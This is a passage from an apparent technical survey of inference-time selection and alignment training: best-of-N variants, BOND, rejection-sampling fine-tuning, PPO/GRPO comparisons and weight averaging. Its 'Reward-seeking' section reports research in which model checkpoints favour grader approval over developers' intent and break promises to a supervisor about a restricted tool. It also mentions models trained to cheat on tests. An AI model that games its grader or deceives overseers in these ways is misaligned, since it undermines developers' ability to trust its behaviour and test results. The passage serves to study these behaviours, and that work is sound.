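Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of test and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each case but kept N at 8,192. The results are good evidence that pessimism limits the damage from too large an N, but not that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Their theory predicts little difference on these tests, because a tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

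### A different verdict under win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) changes both the goal and the measure of reward-model error. The goal is a high win rate over the reference model, judged by true quality. The error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, is essentially how often the reward model ranks two random answers in the wrong order. The paper proves that, under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It also proves that Huang and colleagues' rule, even with the best $\beta$, can do worse than Sriraman and Block's own alternative by an arbitrarily large factor.

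The conclusions differ because a win rate doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. An answer at the 99th percentile beats a random answer 99% of the time, and one at the 99.99th percentile does so 99.99% of the time. Even if the second answer's reward is ten times as high, choosing the first lowers the win rate by less than one percentage point. The cases in which Huang and colleagues prove best-of-N suboptimal depend on rare answers that greatly affect the expected reward but barely affect the win rate.

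Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually the more natural goal, because labelers compare answers and never observe a numerical true reward. Doubling all of a reward model's scores also changes its squared error but not its choice of answer. These arguments are good for ordinary chat but weaker where a few answers could do serious harm, because a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one each count as one loss in a win rate. Evaluations often compare a model with a different, stronger one. The guarantee extends to that case, but it weakens in proportion to how much more likely the other model is to give some answers.

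Best-of-N can still hack the reward under this measure, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Keep the top $\lceil N/M \rceil$, where $M$ is a fixed number.
3. Return one of these at random.

As N grows, the variant approaches a random choice from the top $1/M$ of the reference model's answers. It makes no answer more than about $M$ times as likely as the reference model does, and the guarantee on its win rate doesn't worsen with N. In the earlier example, where one answer in 1,000 is bad, best-of-3,200 returns a bad answer 96% of the time. With the same 3,200 samples and $M = 32$, the variant returns one about 3% of the time, and its true win rate is about 95%.

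The developer still has to choose $M$. If $M$ is too large, the variant returns too many overrated answers, just as best-of-N does. Sriraman and Block offer proofs but no experiments, and expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune N.

Beirami and colleagues had already analyzed another way to reach the same distribution, by sampling until an answer's score passes a threshold. If one answer in 16 passes, this takes 16 samples on average and has a win rate of 96.9% with a perfect ranker, against 94.1% for best-of-16. But it moves the policy further from the original model, with a KL divergence of 2.77 nats instead of at most 1.84. Sampling to a threshold therefore gets more reward from the same compute, while best-of-N gets a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The threshold has to suit the prompt, and by chance a prompt can take many more samples than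 average.

### Soft best-of-N and hedging

*Soft best-of-N* also avoids always taking the top answer. It returns answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{k r_i}}{\sum_j e^{k r_j}}$$

When $k$ is 0, the choice is random, and as $k$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. For four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the rules aim for these probabilities:

| Rule | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
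| Best-of-N | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-N, $k=10$ | 72% | 27% | 1% | <1% |
| Inference-time pessimism, $\beta=0.2$ | 54% | 42% | 4% | 0% |
| Random choice from the top half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The last three rules give up some reward-model score for a good chance of avoiding the answer that scored 0.9, in case that answer is bad. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this hedging in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their method, HedgeTune, finds how much to hedge using a calibration set of answers that have both reward-model scores and trusted quality scores. It converts the reward-model scores to ranks and solves for the N or $k$ at which expected true quality stops rising. For soft best-of-N, this is the point where rank and true quality are no longer correlated among the answers the rule returns.

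HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, but the theorem is too general as stated. Suppose a model's answers are ranked by reward-model score, and they are bad below the 50th percentile, good from the 50th to the 99th, bad from the 99th to the 99.99th, and good above that. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 49% of the time at N = 1, 90% at 10, 10% at 1,000 and almost always at 100,000, so expected quality has two turning points. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as reward-model score rises. A developer who isn't sure of that should test a wide range of N and not stop when quality first drops.

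In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and made the reward model wrong only for the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower true quality. Soft best-of-N with the best $k$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 samples on. They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labeled by a larger gold model, and used each to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where reward hacking occurred, a well-chosen $k$ reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall. Where a reward model's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was $k = 0$, which ignores the reward model.

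Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which sets the number of answers to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. The average number of answers therefore doesn't have to be a whole number. If reward scores are uniformly distributed, the resulting policy is within about 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. In the experiments, its true reward also rose and then fell, so Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself.

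### Adapting to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects an answer to each prompt, based on how the answers' scores are distributed near the maximum. They argue that when many answers score close to the maximum, picking the very highest score gains little and carries more risk that the score is an error, but that the rule should strongly favor high scores when they are rare.

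Their algorithm scales scores to between 0 and 1 and estimates a number $\hat\kappa$ from roughly the top $\sqrt N$ of them. A value of 1 corresponds to uniform scores, with 10% of answers within 0.1 of the maximum. At 4, about 56% are that close, and at 0.25 only one in 10,000 is. The algorithm then sets

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}, \qquad w_i = \big[1+(\alpha-1)\,k\,r_i\big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

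where $\kappa_0$ is a typical value across prompts, and returns an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, this is soft best-of-N. At 2, the weight rises only linearly with the score.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with 1 to 1,024 samples on GSM8K, the harder MATH problem set, parts of the MMLU knowledge test, and AlpacaFarm's chat instructions. With many samples, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically lost true reward, while pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than pessimism and avoided the later drop seen with best-of-N and soft best-of-N.

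However, the pessimistic rule that Hsu and colleagues describe leaves out the threshold $\theta$ that Huang and colleagues subtract. Without it, an answer that scores 0.9 can be at most 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.2, while the original rule can exclude the weaker answer entirely. The comparison may therefore make pessimism look more conservative than it is. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate $\hat\kappa$ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, which is more than most products could practically generate per reply. Because $\hat\kappa$ comes from the reward model's scores alone, it can't show whether a cluster of high scores belongs to good answers or overrated ones.

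### Choosing N from data

Each of these rules has at least one setting that depends on how good the reward model is, so a developer needs some evidence of the answers' true quality to choose that setting. HedgeTune needs a trusted score for every answer in its calibration set. Schweisthal and colleagues' method needs only one observed outcome per prompt, such as whether a user accepted the single answer a product returned.

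Their method estimates how well best-of-N would have done from logs of ordinary, unselected answers. For each logged prompt, the developer samples more answers and finds the fraction $u$ that score below the logged one. If there are no ties, best-of-N would have returned the logged answer $Nu^{N-1}$ times as often as the reference model did. At N = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 34 and one at the 90th gets 0.08. Averaging the logged outcomes with these weights estimates the true quality of best-of-64 before deployment.

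At large N, a few logged answers receive nearly all the weight, which makes the average noisy. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore combine it with a model that predicts outcomes. The model estimates the outcome of the answers best-of-N would choose, and the weighted logs correct its errors. In a simulation with a deliberately faulty model, the model's predictions alone were off by 0.049 at N = 8 and 0.369 at N = 256, while the combined estimate was off by 0.001 and 0.003. The 95% confidence interval still widened from 0.052 to 0.455, so the logs provide much less information about large N than about small N.

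The developer can then choose the N with the highest estimated quality. A more cautious rule, *Safe Improvement*, computes a confidence interval for each N's gain over a single sample. It picks the N whose interval has the highest lower end, or N = 1 if no lower end is above zero. The intervals account for testing several values of N. With enough data, and at the 95% level, the chosen N is worse than a single sample at most about 5% of the time.

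Schweisthal and colleagues tested these rules on GSM8K with the language model Qwen3.5-4B and the OASST reward model, a pairing in which a large N lowers accuracy. Always using N = 256 was often harmful, as was relying on the predictions alone. Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate. Its guarantee covers average quality across prompts, so the chosen N may still be too large for some prompts.

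### When selection at serving time is worth its cost

A product that answers a million prompts with best-of-16 has to generate and score 16 million answers. It can generate the 16 answers to each prompt in parallel, but it can't show the user any text until the reward model has compared the finished answers. If developers instead train the model on selected answers, they do the selection once, and each later reply needs only one sample.

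Choosing among answers at serving time makes the most sense when the developer can't change the model's weights, or when replies are few and each is valuable. It also suits tasks with a reliable checker, such as code with thorough tests, where reward hacking is much less of a concern and the system can stop sampling at the first answer that passes. With a learned reward model, 4 to 16 samples capture most of the possible win rate and limit how often the reward model selects a rare, overrated answer. A larger N is worthwhile only if an outside measure of quality, not the reward model's score, is still rising with N.

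## Training on the chosen answers, and what PPO adds

Developers can move the extra computation of best-of-N from serving to training by teaching the policy to write the kind of answer that selection would have returned. The simplest method trains the policy on the winning answers alone, while others also use the losing answers or the rank of every answer.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning repeats a short cycle:

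1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Keep the answer that the reward model scores highest, or every answer that a checker marks correct.
3. Run SFT on the kept answers.
4. Start again from the new policy.

The third step uses the ordinary SFT loss, which is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of its training answers. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round can therefore make a policy at most as good as best-of-N from the starting model. Repeating the cycle raises this limit. If a policy already writes best-of-4 answers, choosing the best of four of its answers is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that resampling from the latest model was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the first one.

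Meta typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The best of 10 answers ranks at the 91st percentile on average, and the best of 30 at the 97th. The answers usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round, or from the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill.

Raising the sampling temperature makes the answers more varied, so there is more to choose from. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta found that the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers from an already aligned model was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best value changed during training, so Meta had to readjust it. Meta sampled only from its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on that model's chosen answers.

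Repeated selection can also cause forgetting. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2's chat model only on answers from the second, and the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. The company reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

Selection cannot teach a skill that none of the sampled answers shows. Cohere worked around this for Command A by keeping human-written answers to prompts its models failed on. For multilingual data, it collected answers from all its specialists and used the reward model to choose among them. Human evaluators found that the chosen answers were often at least as good as the human-written reference answers.

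A developer can also use selection to transfer skills from one model to another. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained with two stages of reinforcement learning. Between the two stages, the developers sampled four answers per question from the first-stage policy and filtered them by correctness and other criteria. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the roughly one million examples that remained, and started the second stage from that copy.

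Imitating the winning answers may be the wrong goal if the developer will still use best-of-N at serving time. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both average 50% with one sample, but with four samples and a perfect checker, the first still solves 50% and the second about 94%. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes inference-aware fine-tuning, which applies the training loss to the answer that best-of-N returns and so can favor a model like the second.

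### Pairs of best and worst answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the losing answers. A developer can instead pair the highest-scoring answer $y_b$ with the lowest-scoring one $y_w$ and train on the pair with DPO:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

With four samples, the best and worst answers rank at the 80th and 20th percentiles on average, while the better and worse of two random answers rank at the 67th and 33rd. The wider gap makes the reward model less likely to have ordered the pair wrongly. With a large N, however, the worst answer may be so obviously broken that the policy learns little from it about choosing between two decent answers.

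The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the logarithm for the worse answer falls faster. Adding the SFT loss on the best answer counteracts this.

### BOND: matching the best-of-N distribution

In *BOND* (best-of-N distillation), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use each answer's rank to work out how often best-of-N would return it, and then train the policy to give answers with those probabilities.

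For an answer $y$, let $p_<(y)$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score strictly lower, and $p_\le(y)$ the share that score no higher, which includes $y$ itself. All N samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $p_\le(y)^N$, and all score strictly lower with probability $p_<(y)^N$. If no two different answers tie, best-of-N returns $y$ in the first case but not the second, so its probability is

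$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = p_\le(y)^N - p_<(y)^N$$

Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. All of its answers score no higher than the good one, and half score lower, so the good answer's two shares are 1 and 0.5. At N = 4, its probability is therefore $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%, the chance that at least one of the four samples is good. A model almost never writes the same long answer twice, so a long answer's two shares are nearly equal, and best-of-N multiplies its probability by about $Nu^{N-1}$, where $u$ is its rank, measured as the share of the model's answers that score no higher.

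BOND's objective is to minimize a divergence between the policy and this target:

$$\min_\pi \; D\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}}\big)$$

The target is also the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective that PPO pursues, but with a different reward and a fixed KL coefficient. Leaving out a small correction for repeated answers, these are

$$r_{\text{BOND}}(y) = \log p_\le(y), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

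Choosing N therefore amounts to choosing the strength of the KL penalty. N = 2 corresponds to $\beta = 1$, and N = 64 to $\beta \approx 0.016$.

The logarithm makes avoiding bad answers more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9, but moving from there to the 99th percentile adds only 0.7. The reward also depends only on rank, so rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change it. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make BOND harder to hack. An extremely high score gets no more reward than any other first-place score, but a bad answer still gets the highest possible reward if the reward model ranks it first.

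### Estimating ranks and combining two divergences

The exact rank of an answer is unknown, so BOND estimates it by drawing $k$ answers from the reference model and counting how many score no higher:

$$\hat p_\le(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[r(y_i)\le r(y)\big]$$

With 16 samples, the estimated percentile of an answer at the 90th percentile is typically off by about 7.5 points. The exponent $N-1$ magnifies such errors. Placing that answer at the 95th percentile multiplies its target probability by 1.46 at N = 8 and by about 30 at N = 64.

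BOND combines the two directions of KL divergence that BRAIn and PPO use separately. Minimizing the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\|\pi)$, is the same as SFT on best-of-N winners, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This objective can leave too much probability on mediocre answers.

The backward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{BoN}})$, has the gradient

$$-(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\left(r_{\text{BOND}}(y) - \frac{1}{N-1}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

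Following this gradient downhill is ordinary reinforcement learning with the rank-based reward and a KL penalty. It concentrates the policy on answers with a high target probability and can make them too uniform. BOND minimizes a weighted average of the two, the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-w)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\|\pi) + w\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

Sessa and colleagues tested weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, a news summarization task, using a T5 policy and estimating ranks from 16 samples per prompt. At N = 8, the equal mix reduced both divergences, while training on either divergence alone mainly reduced that one. The equal mix raised the average log rank about as much as the backward divergence alone. The forward divergence alone raised it less, which suggests that only imitating the winners misses some of best-of-N's gain.

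### The moving anchor and J-BOND

A large N increases the compute needed to sample winners and magnifies ranking errors, while a small N limits how far the policy can improve. BOND avoids this trade-off by applying a small N repeatedly. It replaces the fixed reference model with an *anchor*, trains the policy toward the anchor's best-of-2 distribution, and then updates the anchor to the new policy. Ten perfect rounds would match best-of-1,024 sampling from the original model.

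In the summarization experiment, the iterative version of BOND moved the anchor every 1,000 steps and kept raising the reward. Ordinary BOND with N of 4, 8 or 16 soon stopped improving, earliest with the smallest N. At any given KL divergence from the original model, the iterative version did about as well as ordinary BOND.

Sessa and colleagues turned this into a practical algorithm, J-BOND, which needs only three answers per prompt:

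1. The policy writes one answer, and the anchor writes two.
2. The policy takes an SFT step on the better of the anchor's two answers. This estimates the forward part.
3. The policy's own answer gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. A policy-gradient step with this reward, minus a KL term, estimates the backward part.
4. The anchor's weights $\theta_a$ move slightly toward the policy's weights $\theta$, following $\theta_a \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_a + \eta\,\theta$.

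The value $-\log 16$ makes the crude reward match BOND's on average for a median answer. Such an answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, and a quarter of $-\log 16$ is $\log 0.5$, the reward BOND would give it. At the 10th percentile the average reward is −2.25, close to BOND's −2.30. At the 1st percentile it is −2.72 instead of −4.61, so J-BOND penalizes the worst answers less than BOND would.

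### Reward and KL results

The main experiments trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on conversational prompts. Updating the 7-billion-parameter model's anchor a little at every step, with $\eta = 0.02$, gave the same rise in reward as replacing it every 50 steps, but with much less KL divergence. On the smaller model, a larger $\eta$ raised the reward faster. An extra KL penalty toward the anchor slowed the policy's movement and raised its reward at a given KL divergence.

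Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, using two answers per prompt and KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. REINFORCE's results depended heavily on the coefficient, and a large one limited the reward. J-BOND reached a higher reward than every REINFORCE run at the same KL divergence. Its reward kept rising while its divergence grew at a steady rate.

That steady growth means J-BOND has no natural stopping point. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69 nats of divergence once N is large, so a policy whose divergence grows linearly is imitating best-of-N with an exponentially growing N. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that too large an N eventually causes overoptimization. Developers using J-BOND don't have to commit to a KL coefficient, but they still have to decide when to stop training.

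These comparisons measured reward with the same reward model used for training, so the curves show that optimization was efficient but not whether the answers improved. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, whose 7-billion-parameter version beat Mistral 7B on safety and instruction following. The two models differ in many other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of J-BOND.

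### Command A's final phase

In Command A's polishing phase, which follows the second merge of specialists, Cohere used winners, best-versus-worst pairs and online reinforcement learning one after another:

1. *SFT on winners.* Cohere trains the model on the best of four answers to each prompt.
2. *Offline preference training.* Cohere pairs the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones and drops prompts on which the average score is low. It adds pairs of correct and incorrect answers for mathematics, code and instruction following.
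3. *Online reinforcement learning.* The current policy writes two new answers to each prompt, and the reward scores them.

Cohere alternates between the second and third steps until human ratings stop improving.

The offline step uses SRPO, which trains one policy to write answers and another to revise them. The goal is a writing policy whose answers the reviser can't improve. Cohere averages the log-probability over each answer's tokens so that length doesn't dominate the comparison.

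The online step uses Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG). For two answers, it minimizes

$$\left[\Big(R(y_1) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\Big) - \Big(R(y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\Big)\right]^2$$

The loss is zero when the policy has changed the relative odds of the two answers by exactly the amount implied by the difference in their rewards. For the two answers about the blue sky, whose scores differ by 1.5, the odds of the better one must rise 4.5-fold at $\beta = 1$. CoPG needs no value network or clipping. Cohere also adds an SFT loss on high-quality data and a penalty for moving the weights away from the reference model's.

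Cohere credits the alternation with limiting reward hacking, and says that polishing did more than any earlier step to make the model respond safely and helpfully. It gives no ablation for either claim.

Alternating could plausibly help because the offline data include answers verified by tests or known solutions, which can correct a policy that has drifted toward answers the reward model overrates. But Cohere removes a verified pair if its reward model scores the wrong answer higher, and those are the pairs that would best expose the reward model's mistakes. The other offline pairs come from the same reward model's rankings, so they may reinforce its errors.

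### Selection followed by PPO in Llama 2

Meta trained the first four versions of the Llama 2 chat model on selected answers and added PPO only after that. By Meta's own reward models, the third version, trained without PPO, already beat ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version, which included PPO, beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time.

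*Llama 2* distinguishes the two methods by breadth and depth. Selection samples several answers per prompt, while PPO samples only one. But PPO draws each answer from the latest policy, while selection draws a whole round of answers before training on any of them. Meta notes that repeating the rounds reduces this difference.

The PPO stage ran for 200 to 400 iterations, with 512 answers in each. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a full run took roughly 18 to 37 hours. Meta decided when to stop by checking results on held-out prompts.

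Meta plots win rates for the successive versions but doesn't estimate numerically how much PPO contributed. Human raters preferred the finished 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and rated 31.5% as ties, which makes the two about equal. Because PPO came after selection, and each version also had newer preference data, the Llama 2 results don't show whether more rounds of selection would have done as well as adding PPO.

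### Selection compared with PPO and GRPO

Two controlled experiments on problems with checkable answers give a clearer comparison. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics with several methods and tuned each method's settings. Their version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, RAFT, drew four new answers to each of 1,024 prompts in every iteration and trained only on the correct ones. RAFT++ added the probability ratios and clipping that PPO uses. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

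| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT came within 0.2 points of PPO on Qwen and 1.0 on Llama, and RAFT++ beat PPO on both. GRPO beat RAFT++ by less than a point. Learning from failures therefore added little to the final accuracy when every iteration used fresh samples.

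RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first but slowed noticeably after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ policy had fallen quickly, meaning that its answers had become much alike, so it was finding fewer new solutions. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and later results improved.

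REINFORCE did worse than RAFT on Llama, partly because it also trained on prompts for which all four answers were wrong. On such a prompt, it pushes the policy away from the four answers without an example of a better one. Removing these prompts improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. GRPO ignores them automatically, because when all the answers in a group receive the same reward, each has an advantage of zero.

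In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger advantage for GRPO when selection used a single batch of old samples. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and report one number, such as a count or a median. Chaudhry drew 192 answers per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. For each set of prompts, Chaudhry used the best of nine settings for selection, but only one published recipe for GRPO.

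After training on prompts that the original model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy on new problems and rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 66.9%. The original model scored 67.3%. On two other sets of prompts, where both methods drew the same number of samples, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points.

Sampling from the updated policy over three rounds of selection raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The remaining 7.7 points may come from GRPO's learning from failures or from its refreshing the samples more often (300 times). Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that frequent refreshing matters a great deal, but they used different models and a different task.

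GRPO also gives more weight to difficult prompts. In Chaudhry's mixed set, about a third of the prompts were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for selection training came from them. GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. If only one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, seven times the advantage of about 0.4 that each correct answer gets when seven in eight are correct. On hard test problems, GRPO raised accuracy from 29% to between 41% and 58%, while selection did no better than the untrained model.

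Online training didn't expand the set of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the original model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO models about 96%. GRPO made occasional successes reliable, which best-of-N with a perfect checker also does at serving time.

Chaudhry tested one synthetic task and one model, with three runs per setting. GRPO's answers were also longer, and more of them hit the length limit. Even if every selection answer that hit the limit had been correct, GRPO would still have led by 6 to 8 points. Neither experiment used a learned reward model. Both measured what online training gains when the reward is nearly perfect, so they don't show how it behaves when the reward can be hacked.

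### Reward-seeking

Fresh samples also give a policy more chances to discover what its grader rewards. The policy may then learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeker behaves well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. Ordinary tests therefore can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that shares its developers' aims.

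Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by training two copies of a model on synthetic articles and papers to give them opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain behavior while users or developers wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies showed the behavior measures how much the model follows the grader's preference over that of users or developers.

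The team applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. On questions of coding style, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between users, developers and a fictional EU regulation changed comparatively little, so training had mainly increased the grader's influence.

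The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
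|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only in that condition would have concluded that further training had improved it.

To validate the measure, the team applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, this training raised the shift toward the grader's preference on one coding feature from 33 to 86 percentage points. A Kimi K2.5 model that had not learned to cheat as thoroughly shifted far less.

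These results don't show that online reinforcement learning is worse than selection in this respect. The o3 experiment has no comparison model that learned only from selected answers, and selection also favors whatever the grader rewards. Online training may just do so more strongly, since it can repeatedly build on strategies that were rewarded earlier in training.

### Choosing a reward model for online training

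A reward model that judges a fixed set of answers well may work poorly for training a policy whose answers keep changing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of language-model judge for creative writing. One kind was trained with GRPO and reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, while the other was trained with SFT and gave only its choice. The policies were trained with online DPO, writing two new stories per prompt for the judge to compare. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard.

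At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the answer-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak quality. Accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality even within one reasoning judge's training run, where a checkpoint that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later one that was 82.3% accurate.

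The gold judge may have favored policies from answer-only judges, because it was also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family. In a small check with a different Qwen3 judge, those policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, little better than chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating began with the same line. The gold judge evidently did not penalize this repetition enough, so its ratings are a doubtful measure of good writing.

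The experiment shows that accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to choose a reward model for online training, but not that answer-only judges are better in general. A developer can instead run a short trial with each candidate, including earlier checkpoints, and have people or an unrelated judge compare the resulting policies. The trial should be long enough to reveal a decline, because in Raychev and colleagues' experiments the policies trained with reasoning judges lost about twice as much quality between their peak and the end of training.

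## Averaging checkpoints to recover lost abilities

Developers can undo part of the alignment tax without further training by averaging the aligned model's weights with those of the checkpoint from before the alignment stage. They also average several runs of the same stage, or successive checkpoints of one run. These models share a task or a training line, so they conflict less than specialists from different domains.

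### Why the average of two models can beat both

Averaging checkpoints became popular through work on image classifiers. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image-and-text model CLIP twice from the same weights to classify ImageNet images. They measured the error at points on the plane through the starting model and the two fine-tuned ones. The error formed a single basin, with all three models on its slopes and the lowest error between them.

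If the basin is roughly a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix $H$, the loss of an average of two models is

$$L\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) = \frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2} - \frac{1}{8}(\theta_1-\theta_2)^{\top} H\, (\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

The last term, the gain from averaging, grows with the square of the distance between the models, so averaging two nearly identical models helps very little. If a ridge separates the models, the loss curves downward along the line between them and the gain becomes a penalty. A high learning rate can move a fine-tuned model out of the shared basin, and Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging worked poorly for such models.

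A *soup* is an average of the weights of several fine-tuned models. A *uniform soup* averages all of them. A *greedy soup* starts with the model that is most accurate on validation data, then tries adding the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the soup's validation accuracy doesn't fall. The table shows the results for 72 CLIP models with different training settings.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets |
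|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of outputs | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The shifted test sets contain sketches, unusual viewpoints and other pictures unlike the training data. Averaging helped much more on these sets than on ImageNet itself, which suggests that it may help preserve abilities outside the fine-tuning task.

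### Averaging over steps, over runs, and with the starting model

Three kinds of average are common in alignment training, and they correct different things:

- *Over steps.* Each training update is noisy, and averaging successive checkpoints smooths the noise out. An exponential moving average, the rule that updates J-BOND's anchor, does this continuously. If each step moves the average 1% of the way toward the current weights, the last 69 steps carry about half the weight. The checkpoints of a single run are similar, which limits the gain.
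- *Over runs.* Several runs start from the same model but use different random seeds, data or settings. As with averaged reward models, the average weakens what only one run learned, but it is unlikely to restore an ability that every run has lost.
- *Before and after alignment.* The developer interpolates between the model that entered an alignment stage and the model that left it. This is the direct remedy for an alignment tax, but it also undoes part of the alignment.

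### Tracing reward against lost ability

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before alignment and $\theta_1$ the weights after it. The interpolated model is

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

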